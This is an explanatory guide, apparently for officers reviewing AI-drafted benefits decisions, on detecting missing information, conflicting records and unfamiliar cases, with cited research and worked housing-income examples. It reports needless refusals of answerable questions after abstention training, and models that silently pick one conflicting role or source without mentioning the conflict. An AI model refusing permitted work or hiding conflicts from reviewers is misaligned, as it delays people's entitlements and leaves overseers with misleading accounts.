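The absence of an objection from the system is only weak evidence that a file is complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files lack a decisive fact, and the system behaves like Qwen before the extra training, which answered every complete question. It abstains on 21 of the incomplete files and answers the other 979 files, of which 79, or about 8 percent, lack the fact. Seeing no objection therefore lowers the officer's estimate of the chance that a file is incomplete only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

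Later models also have trouble with underspecified questions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering questions from documents over several turns of conversation, reports that these were the hardest category for every model tested. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.32 on them and Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.34, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 on answerable questions. The competition's organisers had also found that models tended to commit to one plausible interpretation, even when instructed to ask for more information.

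*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and replaces the correct option with a wrong one, so it doesn't test whether models notice missing facts in a case file. With the correct option present, the models abstained on 0 to 63 percent of questions, with Astra abstaining most. Replacing that option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. An office that switches models could see many more abstentions, or almost none, even if its files stayed the same.

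### Signs of a gap in the answer

Some drafts contain traces of a missing fact, such as an assumption that appears midway but not in the conclusion. The working might include "assuming all three people still live at the address", while the last line reads only "eligible". Tsvilodub and colleagues marked where each model's reasoning first mentioned missing information, and found that it came within about the first quarter of the text, after which the models carried on reasoning. A reviewer who reads only the end of a long explanation is therefore likely to miss the mention of missing information.

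A sentence that names a fact, such as who lives in the flat, is a better cue than a general expression of doubt. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the AI judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it counted more responses as abstentions but was less precise, especially with models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work.

Invented default values are another sign that information is missing. In a limited reading of failed answers, Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that models tended to estimate missing numbers, for instance by calculating with a "common" number of students on a campus. Words such as "typical", "standard" and "usually" can introduce a default, but some defaults appear without them. Multiplying a weekly wage by four to get a monthly one, for example, assumes a 28-day month. The reviewer should treat any number that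 doesn't come from the file or the rule as an assumption.

It is harder to notice a question that is missing from the draft. If the application form is a year old, an experienced officer would ask who lives in the household now, and a draft decision that doesn't include this question deserves a closer check. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied conversations in which a user revealed the details of a task one at a time. Models often answered too early, but this did little harm because they revised their answers when the remaining details arrived. A draft decision won't be revised in this way unless the officer asks for the missing detail.

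Reviewers can also work out which question the draft answers. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this check. The system infers the question from the model's reasoning alone, compares it with the original, and abstains if the two differ too much. In tests of four models on nine datasets, it did better than five alternatives in 33 of the 36 combinations. Averaged over the datasets, 70 to 76 percent of its decisions about whether to abstain were right, depending on the model.

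An officer can do something similar on paper, although the researchers did not test people. The office asked whether this household is eligible, but the housing draft answers "Is $1,850 below the limit for three people?" Comparing the two questions shows which fact is missing.

All these checks are limited because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and many systems show only the finished draft. The officer can still trace the numbers and look for the missing question, but may have no way to find a dropped assumption.

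People can recognise incomplete questions fairly well when someone asks them to. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person first labelled questions as "answerable" or "not definitively answerable". They identified the unanswerable ones more often than chance and did better than every reasoning model in the comparison, even though the models' instructions also included a warning that information might be missing. These participants saw no AI answer, whereas people who saw one in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments almost stopped saying that they didn't know. These results suggest that a review form should ask whether the file is complete before it shows the draft, though neither study tested such a form.

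### Getting models to abstain, and what it costs

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without making it much less precise. They doubt that it improves the model's underlying ability to reason about uncertainty. Gu and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, and compared this with two kinds of training:

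| Method | DeepSeek: abstained on incomplete questions | DeepSeek: answered complete questions | Qwen: abstained on incomplete questions | Qwen: answered complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Prompt | 52.7% | 99.6% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
| Rewards for abstaining | 52.7% | 99.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 92.4% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

The prompt did as well as the simpler training and caused very few needless refusals. An office that can edit its system's instructions could try a prompt like this first, although a third to a half of the incomplete questions still got an answer.

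Gu and colleagues developed Judge-Then-Solve, a method that makes a model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the information given and what it has to find, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and explain why. In one example, the model declines to calculate how many slices of a pizza are left because the question doesn't include the total number. The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 example responses. They then rewarded them for following the format, acting on the verdict, and answering correctly when the question was answerable and abstaining when it wasn't.

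After this training, the models abstained in more than 99 percent of the cases where they noticed a gap, but Qwen still failed to notice 27 percent of the gaps. The training also made both models refuse some questions they could have answered, even though it penalised needless refusals.

On the 1,000 files from the earlier calculation, a system that performed like DeepSeek after this training would abstain on 157, of which 68 were complete. Among the 843 files it answered, only about 1.4 percent would lack a decisive fact. An answer would now be evidence that the file was complete, but more than four in ten refusals would be needless. If only 10 of the 1,000 files were incomplete, about nine in ten refusals would be needless. The test questions were mostly mathematics and exam problems, so an office would have to measure its own rates.

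A needless refusal that names the supposedly missing fact delays the officer by a few minutes, because the officer can look for that fact in the file. If the refusal mentions only a lack of information, the household may have to send a document again and wait longer for its money.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to limit such drawbacks by penalising any reasoning after the first mention of missing information. Abstention improved in all four models they trained, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. A simpler penalty on response length lowered that accuracy by about 9 points.

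Other researchers try to detect missing information from inside the model. As a model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states, and a simple statistical classifier, or probe, can learn which patterns in them go with unanswerable questions. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers publish the internals. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six such models and, in four of them, used the probe to replace the answer with a refusal when it classified the question as unanswerable. This increased the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points compared with no intervention.

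The gate also failed badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. The researchers had set its threshold on other kinds of data, and in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1-8B, it fired on 94 to 99 percent of the mathematics problems, half of which were answerable. It never fired on questions about short passages of text. The probes still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance in most datasets, but the right threshold differed from one kind of question to another. In all four models, a one-line instruction to abstain outperformed the gate by 5 to 9 percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their gates as a safeguard.

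## Finding out whether the information conflicts

A file can contain every fact on the reviewer's list and still support two different answers. In the housing case, the draft mentions only the payslip, which shows $1,850 for the month, but the bank statement shows deposits of $2,150. The limit for three people is $2,000, so the household is eligible based on the payslip but over the limit based on the bank statement.

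An officer who checks the draft's $1,850 against the payslip will find a match. To discover the conflict, the officer has to look for the household's income in a record the draft doesn't mention.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two supplied records can disagree, but so can a record and the model's training, an answer and the evidence it cites, or two parts of the same answer. Each calls for a different check:

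| Conflict between | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two supplied records | The payslip shows $1,850 and the bank statement shows $2,150 | Look up the same fact in every record that should contain it |
| A record and the model's training | The file contains this year's income limit, but the model learned last year's | Look for figures in the draft that appear in no supplied document |
| The answer and its cited evidence | The draft cites one person's payslip for the income of the whole household | Open the cited passage and compare it with the claim |
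| Parts of the answer | One line gives an income of $1,850 a month and another gives $25,800 a year | Convert the figures to the same unit and redo the arithmetic |

Information can conflict with the model's training only if it concerns something the model could have learned, such as a published limit. The model never learned this household's wages, though it may have learned what wages are typical.

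### Comparing the payslip with the bank statement

Two different figures contradict each other only if they measure the same thing, over the same period and in the same unit. The officer can check each of these three conditions.

A payslip and a bank statement don't measure the same thing. A payslip records what one employer paid one person, while a bank statement records all the money that reached an account, which two people may share. If the employer deducts nothing, the full $1,850 reaches the account and $300 is left to explain. Tax can't explain the $300, because it makes deposits smaller than wages. If the employer had deducted $200, wages would account for only $1,650 of the deposits, and the officer would have $500 to explain.

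The payslip might cover four weeks and the bank statement a calendar month. A year has 13 four-week periods, so the monthly wage would be $1,850 × 13/12, or about $2,004. This doesn't explain deposits of $2,150, but it would put the household over the limit based on the payslip alone.

If two figures differ because of a unit mistake, the ratio between them is usually recognisable: 12 for a year and a month, about 4.3 for a month and a week, or 100 for dollars and cents. Here the ratio is 1.16, so a unit mistake is unlikely.

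The officer then looks through the individual deposits for the extra $300. If the rule counts wages for the month but not refunds, the answer depends on what the money was:

| Source of the extra $300 | Do the records contradict each other? | Answer for three people |
|---|---|---|
| Wages from a second job | No, the payslip covers only one job | Not eligible |
| A refund from a shop | No, a refund isn't wages | Eligible |
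| Last month's wages, paid late | No, they belong to another period | Eligible |
| A larger payment for the same work and month than the payslip shows | Yes | Unknown until the employer explains it |

Only the last row describes a real contradiction. With a second job, both records are accurate but the draft is still wrong, so the officer can't stop after finding that the records are compatible.

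The payslip is better evidence of what the employer paid, and the bank statement is better evidence of what arrived, but the rule determines which amount counts as income. If the records really contradict each other, the officer needs evidence from someone else, such as the employer. Financial auditors face the same task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on audit work, describes an auditor who has to follow up errors and inconsistencies among files from the client or from third parties such as banks.

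A conflict is easier to find if one of the records doesn't depend on anyone's account of events. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI in environmental law enforcement, gives the example of an interview in which someone claims a treatment facility was operating normally, while electricity records show it had been inactive for a long time.

Experienced reviewers often miss conflicts between documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three people experienced in checking loan applications 42 to 47 financial documents each. AI agents had changed the names, addresses and account numbers, but not the amounts or dates. The researchers knew this created mismatches and left them in. The reviewers did not know the files had been altered.

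Reviewers raised a concern based on a real alteration in 9 of 23 judgements when a mismatch appeared within one document, but in 5 of 78 when the mismatch was only between documents. No reviewer reported the account mismatches between bank statements and payslips. Several said that savings statements looked edited, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands and layout.

Three reviewers are too few for a reliable rate, and the study had no unaltered files for comparison. The job advertisement also suggested one to three hours for the whole package, or about four minutes per document at most. Still, the results are what one would expect if people read documents one at a time. An office could make the documents easier to compare by having officers write the income figure from each document on one line, with its period and source.

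### How models handle conflicting records

An AI system that reads both documents could in principle tell the user that they disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested whether 12 models, including GPT-5.2, would do so. They planted two contradictory statements in a collection of news articles. For example, the original singer of an invented band was John Delcroft in one article and John Ashwren in another. They then asked each model who the singer was.

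With about 1,000 words of text, no model gave both names more than 1 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 of its answers. With 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 answers.

The instructions were partly responsible, because they told the models to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers (37 percent). A form with room for only one income figure could hide a conflict that the model would otherwise have mentioned. The researchers also ran reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, so the same models might do better at a higher one.

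Models that give one answer when sources conflict don't reliably choose the better source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pairs of tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, place or organisation. They attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

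Case files often repeat information. The applicant may copy $1,850 from the payslip onto the form, and a colleague may copy it from the form into a note. The figure then appears three times in the file but has only one origin. The officer should count origins rather than documents, and has reason to suspect that a model won't do this.

Schuster and colleagues also gave the models the option "Can't be answered", which was the right response when nothing showed which table was correct. When no sources were named, Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59 percent, while the smallest and largest OLMo-2 models gave it 0.2 percent. These models are older and mostly smaller than the ones an office would buy today.

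Some models fail to mention conflicts that they can identify when asked. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-size models pairs of conflicting roles, such as acting for both the buyer and the seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 percent of responses. While carrying out a task, they stated the conflict in only 22 percent of responses and mentioned some tension in another 36 percent. In 45 percent of the task responses, the model simply followed one role.

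Lee and colleagues tested conflicting instructions, so the rates may differ for conflicting documents. They also found that 35 percent of the responses that looked like compromises leaned towards one side. When the conflict is about a fact, a compromise can also produce an answer that neither source gives. For example, the average of $1,850 and $2,150 is $2,000, which is exactly on the limit.

### Asking about conflicts directly

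Models mention more conflicts when asked, so an officer could tell the system to look for contradictions in the file. This helps, but not enough to rely on. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which the best models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions. When the models looked for naturally occurring contradictions in documents, only about half of those they reported were real.

A narrower question may work better. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into separate claims and compare every claim with every document. They label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and a claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The housing draft would produce this grid:

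| Claim in the draft | Payslip | Bank statement | Table of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household's monthly income is $1,850 | Supports | Contradicts | Irrelevant |
| The limit for three people is $2,000 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Supports |

Many automated checks treat a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. The housing draft would get a perfect score on such a check.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the labels, the method found 90 percent of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 examples and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2 percent of the examples without one. Many of the conflicts were artificial, such as a passage with the wrong author's name, and messy case files will probably be harder. The method doesn't distinguish contradictions from differences in date. For example, one test question is about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, and the documents give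 different figures from different times. An officer would still have to go through the questions about meaning, period and unit.

Liu and colleagues then applied the method to answers that GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B gave to 100 contentious questions on which the supplied documents disagreed. For about half of the claims in the answers, some documents supported the claim and others opposed it. Prompts that asked for more balance barely changed this share, which fell from 51 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

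Suppliers' test scores may not reveal this weakness. Some of the documents in *FinancialAuditBench* are inconsistent with each other, but its graders skip the parts of the work affected by missing or imperfect information, so that the AI isn't marked down unfairly. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a system handles inconsistencies well.

### When a record contradicts the model's training

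Income limits change, so a model may have learned several versions of the same limit. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this an intra-memory conflict and suggests it can make a model's answers unstable. If the file also contains the current limit, the model has to use that one instead of any it has learned.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often five models follow a document that contradicts their training. He asked 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and put a false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In a second version, the model first answered without the false sentence and then saw it in the next message. In a third, with 100 of the questions, the instructions told the model to use its own knowledge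 because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | False sentence from the start | After answering first | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

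When instructed to use only the document, the models almost always gave the false answer. Models that had already answered kept their answers more often when the fact was well known. Claude, for instance, changed its answer on 95 percent of the obscure facts and 72 percent of the well-known ones.

These figures slightly overstate how readily models give up correct knowledge. Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. The scoring also recorded only which answer the model gave, not whether it mentioned the disagreement. Jeripity Venkata is the sole author.

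A model that follows the file is mostly useful to a benefits office, because this year's table of limits should replace whatever the model learned. But such a model is also unlikely to catch a mistake in the file. If someone attaches last year's table, the draft will probably apply last year's limit, even if the model has learned the new one.

Telling the model to rely on its training would create the opposite risk. The office could instead ask it to report any difference between the supplied limit and the one from its training, although Jeripity Venkata did not test such an instruction. The officer can also check the date on the table in a few seconds.

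Models may be more likely to disregard a record that looks implausible. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied on their training more often as the supplied passage became less plausible. This was correct in those tests, which called for the model's own knowledge. In a benefits office, though, a strange-looking record may be true, so a draft that replaces it with a more ordinary figure is worth questioning.

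### Checking the citations and the draft against itself

A cited passage may not support the draft's claim, or it may support the claim but no longer apply. An officer who opens the passage can see the first problem but may miss the second, for example if the passage gives an outdated income limit.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) includes a test of this second problem, using 111 regulatory documents on rooftop solar power from eight Indian jurisdictions. In the faulty examples, a decision cites a clause that a later one has replaced. No official record linked the old clauses to the new ones, so the researchers used AI to extract the links from the documents and then corrected the ones the test relied on. They also used AI to build the answer key, and it reached a different outcome than they did in 18 of 60 candidate cases. So an office that uses AI to keep track of which rules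 are in force would still need people to check the result.

Contradictions within a draft are the easiest to find, because the officer needs only the draft. If one line gives an income of $1,850 a month and another gives $25,800 a year, at least one must be wrong, because $25,800 a year is $2,150 a month. In this case the contradiction also gives the officer a reason to check the bank statement. The household's size, the dates and the final decision are also worth comparing across the draft, especially between the summary and the working. The housing draft would pass this check because it leaves out the bank statement.

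### Showing disagreement to the reviewer

Displaying what the AI concluded from each source may help reviewers see when the sources disagree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high.

For every listing, GPT-5.1 gave one assessment based on the photographs, one based on the technical specifications and one based on both. All participants saw the combined assessment. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some also saw written explanations, and some saw both additions. The researchers chose listings so that the combined assessment was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

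| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Combined and separate advice | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Combined advice with an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Combined and separate advice with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. This share rose from 61.8 percent with the simplest display to 66.9 percent with the fullest, but the rise reflects both separate advice and explanations. On average, the separate advice added only 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

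Participants followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They did not get better at spotting errors, but following the AI more often improved their results because it was right three times out of four. Accepting every piece of advice would have given a score of 75 percent, higher than any group's average. If participants had changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47 percent of the time, they would have made fewer correct decisions with the fullest display than with the simplest.

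Showing the two assessments separately affected decisions only when they agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they rejected wrong advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent when they couldn't. When the assessments disagreed, showing the disagreement made almost no difference (46.7 percent compared with 46.2 percent).

Disagreement wasn't a sign of error in this study, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether its two assessments agreed or not. Participants also received no feedback from which to learn what disagreement meant, so it would be unfair to conclude that people ignore useful warnings. But they were wrong to treat agreement as confirmation. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, just as three copies of the $1,850 figure can repeat one mistake.

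A benefits system that put a green tick beside each document that agrees with the draft would probably have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, saying how the conflict affects the advice's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of each side separately. They haven't tested these suggestions. For the housing draft, a warning might read: "The payslip shows $1,850 and the bank statement shows $2,150. The limit is $2,000, so the decision depends on what the extra $300 is."

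The housing officer could do more with this warning than the car buyers could with theirs, because the officer can check the bank statement for the $300. But if the system displays only conflicts, officers may take the absence of a warning as proof that the records agree. Before introducing such warnings, the office should plant conflicts in test files and count how many the system misses.

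## Recognising a case unlike those the system was built and tested on

Suppose the housing officer has confirmed that all three people live at the address and that the extra $300 in the bank account was a shop refund. The file is now complete and consistent, but the officer still needs to know whether the system's past accuracy applies to a household like this one.

### Three ways in which cases change

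Statisticians distinguish three ways the cases a system receives can differ from the cases it was built on. They write x for the content of a file and y for the right answer. P(x) is how common each kind of file is, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y given x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a particular file.

| What changes | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) changes, but P(y given x) doesn't | A seasonal employer opens nearby, so more applicants have irregular incomes, but the rule is the same |
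| The outcome frequencies (label shift) | P(y) changes, but P(x given y) doesn't | More grown-up children have left home, but the files of the households they left look much as such files always did |
| The relation between them (concept shift) | P(y given x) changes | The income limit for three people falls from $2,000 to $1,800 |

When only the inputs change, the right answer for each file stays the same. Accuracy can still fall because the system has learned an approximation, which may be good only where it had plenty of examples. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reported that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on two sets of shifted data than on validation data, the examples that developers hold back to estimate accuracy on new data.

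In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained a simple classifier to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. They deliberately trained it only on defendants aged 25 or over. It was right 68.4 percent of the time on other defendants from that age group and 55.0 percent of the time on younger ones. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. If the researchers had divided the defendants into training and test groups at random, as developers usually do, most of this weakness would not have shown up in the test.

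A change in how often each outcome occurs matters when the file doesn't settle the answer and the system has to guess. Suppose 40 percent of households that someone has left have an application form more than six months old, compared with 20 percent of other households. If someone has left 20 percent of all households, an old form means a 33 percent chance that someone has gone, so "still three people" is the better guess. If that share rises to 50 percent, the chance becomes 67 percent, and the better guess is that someone has gone. Old forms are still twice as common among households that someone has left, but a system that relies on the earlier frequencies will now guess wrong about most households with old forms.

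A change in the relation is the hardest to notice because the file can stay the same. A household of three with $1,850 a month is eligible under the old limit but not the new one. The three changes can also occur together. For instance, a lower limit may discourage some people from applying, which also changes the inputs.

### Signs that a case is unfamiliar

Officers can rarely apply these definitions directly to a general language model. Developers train such models on enormous collections of text that they seldom describe in full, and then on examples and human ratings that they mostly keep private. So an officer can't look up how many households like this one were in the training data.

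Even a complete list of the cases the system was built and tested on would not show whether a new case is like them, because similar wording doesn't make two cases similar. Two forms that differ by a single letter, "lives with parents" and "lived with parents", can require different decisions.

It is easier to find out about the tests. A supplier can describe the cases in its evaluation, and the office knows which drafts it has audited. The officer can compare a new file with those cases and look for observable signs of a difference:

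| Sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A recent rule change | The income limit fell last month | Whether the tests came before or after the change |
| A rare population | The household lives on seasonal fishing | How many such households the tests included |
| An unusual combination | The applicant earns $1,850 a month for 30 hours of work a week | Whether the facts make sense together, as well as separately |
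| Another language or jurisdiction | The payslip is in Polish, or the applicant has just moved from another state | Whether the tests covered that language or that state's rules |
| An altered version of a familiar problem | A special scheme compares income after rent with the limit, instead of income before rent | Whether the draft follows the altered wording or the usual rule |
| A use outside the documented tests | The office tested the system on new applications and now uses it for appeals | What task the test report describes |

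A slightly altered version of a common case is deceptive because it looks safe. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI systems failed rephrased riddles. It describes this as part of a "jagged frontier", where AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. An officer therefore can't assume that a system that handles complicated appeals will also handle a small change to an ordinary application.

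The officer's surprise is an unreliable sign that a case is unlike those the system was built and tested on. In a pilot study with 15 people, Liu and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with the AI when its explanation contradicted their intuitions. One asked why the classifier associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release, when the opposite seemed more natural. That pattern came from the training data, so the participant's surprise did not show that the case was unlike that data. Conversely, an experienced officer may have seen hundreds of seasonal fishers even though the system's tests included none.

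### Automatic detection

Software can also look for unfamiliar cases. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes two common approaches. One uses the confidence of a classifier that already sorts cases into categories. The other uses only past cases and flags a new case that falls outside the region they occupy.

**Classifier confidence.** A classifier scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. This internal calculation is separate from any confidence a chatbot expresses in words. The detector flags a case as unfamiliar if the highest probability is too low.

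The weakness of this method is that a classifier can be very confident about a case unlike any it has encountered. Suppose a developer trains one on incomes between $1,000 and $3,000, and it learns this formula for a household of three:

P(eligible) = 1 / (1 + e^((income − 2,000)/100))

An income of $1,950 gives a probability of 62 percent, $1,850 gives 82 percent, and zero gives more than 99.99 percent. Yet the training data included nobody without an income, and someone with none might live on savings that a different rule takes into account. The detector would flag the ordinary $1,950 case and pass the unfamiliar zero-income case, because this classifier's confidence depends on a case's distance from the $2,000 limit rather than from past cases.

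**Distance from past cases.** The second method, Mahalanobis distance, measures unfamiliarity more directly by calculating how far a case is from past cases. It accounts for how much each measure normally varies and how the measures vary together.

Suppose the office's past applicants had a mean monthly income of $1,550, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of $300. They worked 35 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of 5 hours. The correlation between income and hours was 0.8, so people who worked longer usually earned more.

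The housing applicant earns $1,850 and works 30 hours. The income is one standard deviation above the mean and the hours are one below it, so neither is unusual alone. With z₁ = 1 for income, z₂ = −1 for hours and ρ = 0.8 for the correlation, the squared distance is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10

If past cases follow the usual bell-shaped pattern on both measures, 99 percent of them have a squared distance below 9.21. The applicant's squared distance is above that, and only about one past case in 150 would have one at least as large.

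The combination is unusual because people who worked 30 hours typically earned about $1,310, give or take $180. The applicant earned $1,850, which is about $540 more, or three times that spread. Someone who earned $1,850 for 40 hours would have a squared distance of only 1.1, because people who work longer hours normally earn more.

The result shows the officer which facts to examine together. The applicant earns about $14 an hour, compared with about $10 for the average past applicant. The job may pay better, in which case nothing is wrong. But the payslip may include overtime that won't recur, or the hours on the form may be wrong. The distance doesn't show which explanation is right, so the officer has to ask about the job.

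The same calculation works with more than two measures, although the 99 percent line is then higher. For a language model, a developer could calculate distances between the model's hidden states. An office without access to those can use fields from the file instead. The most useful comparison group is the set of cases the office has audited. If a new case is far from those, the office's measured error rate may not apply to it.

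### Unusual cases can be right, and ordinary ones wrong

A warning that a case is unusual is a reason to check the draft, but it isn't evidence of any particular mistake. In the earlier audit example, nine out of ten drafts for people with irregular incomes were right, but these drafts still needed a longer check because their error rate was higher.

Some differences barely affect accuracy. When Liu and colleagues divided the same defendants by gender instead of age, the classifier's accuracy differed by only 1 percentage point between the group it was trained on and the other group. For a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies, the difference was 3 points. The researchers rejected these divisions because they wanted large drops in accuracy. They also took five random samples and chose the one with the largest drop. Their results therefore show that a new population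 can seriously reduce accuracy, but not how much it usually does.

Treating every unusual case as unsafe can also harm the people concerned. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduces a detector called Detectron. When tested on a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, it quickly flagged photographs of people who were not light-skinned. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a detector that approves a medical model for two new hospitals but not a third, whose patients may then receive worse care. It concludes that developers should still collect more diverse data and not rely on detection alone. If a benefits office sent every unusual file to a slower queue, seasonal workers would routinely wait longer for their money.

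The system can also be wrong about cases that look ordinary. Suppose the limit for three people falls to $1,800 and an applicant earns $1,850 for 40 hours of work. The squared distance is still 1.1 because the income and hours haven't changed, but a draft that applies the old limit is now wrong. A detector that checks only inputs can't detect a change in the rule. It would also miss that a third person had moved out, unless it measured household size and the file was up to date.

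### How detectors fail

Detectors also misjudge which cases are unfamiliar. About 1 percent of ordinary cases cross the 99 percent line by chance. Suppose 10,000 files include 100 from an unfamiliar group, and the detector flags 60 of those. It will miss the other 40 and also flag about 99 of the 9,900 ordinary files, so more than six in ten flagged files will be ordinary.

Mahalanobis distance also works badly if past applicants form separate groups. If half worked about 20 hours a week and half about 40, the mean would be 30 hours, and someone who worked 30 would look typical even though the office had never had such an applicant. Incomes are usually lopsided as well, with a few very high values, so the share of ordinary cases beyond 9.21 may not be 1 percent. An office can count how many of its audited files exceed 9.21 and adjust the cutoff if necessary.

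A threshold that works on one kind of case may fail on another, as happened with the gates that Kamiński and colleagues tested. Those gates were meant to detect unanswerable questions, not unfamiliar cases, but a detector of unfamiliar cases also needs a threshold set on existing data. Gao and colleagues point out that past data contain few unfamiliar cases, which makes a system's performance on them hard to estimate.

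Good test results may therefore reflect an easier task than the one an office faces. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found, in tests with images, sound and motion data, that existing detectors were highly accurate at telling familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar dataset may differ in many ways at once, including the equipment used to record it. An applicant whose hours don't quite fit their income differs much less from familiar cases.

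It is also uncertain how people will respond to a detector's warning. In the same study, the researchers turned the detector's result into a confidence score and showed it to potential users online. Participants trusted predictions with high scores more and were less willing to make a medical decision when the score was low. But *Misplaced Trust* (2020), an experiment with 175 adults, found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident. Users may also take a high score to mean that the answer is right, when it means only that the case resembles past ones.

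### How people rely on AI in unfamiliar cases

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already studying whether people notice when a system is given a case it can't handle well. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examined how people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift, when the inputs are distributed differently from the training data. The same year, Liu and colleagues ran experiments based on the hypothesis that people would be better at spotting AI mistakes in unfamiliar cases, because the change might affect human judgement less.

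Their three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of their release before trial, predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identify someone's profession from a biography. The AI was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features such as age and previous arrests. In the reoffending task, it learned from defendants aged 26 or over, and the unfamiliar cases were younger defendants. In the profession task, it learned from longer biographies, and the unfamiliar ones had fewer than 281 characters.

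For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases, under one of six conditions with different amounts of AI help. The accuracy of people and AI working separately was:

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
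|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

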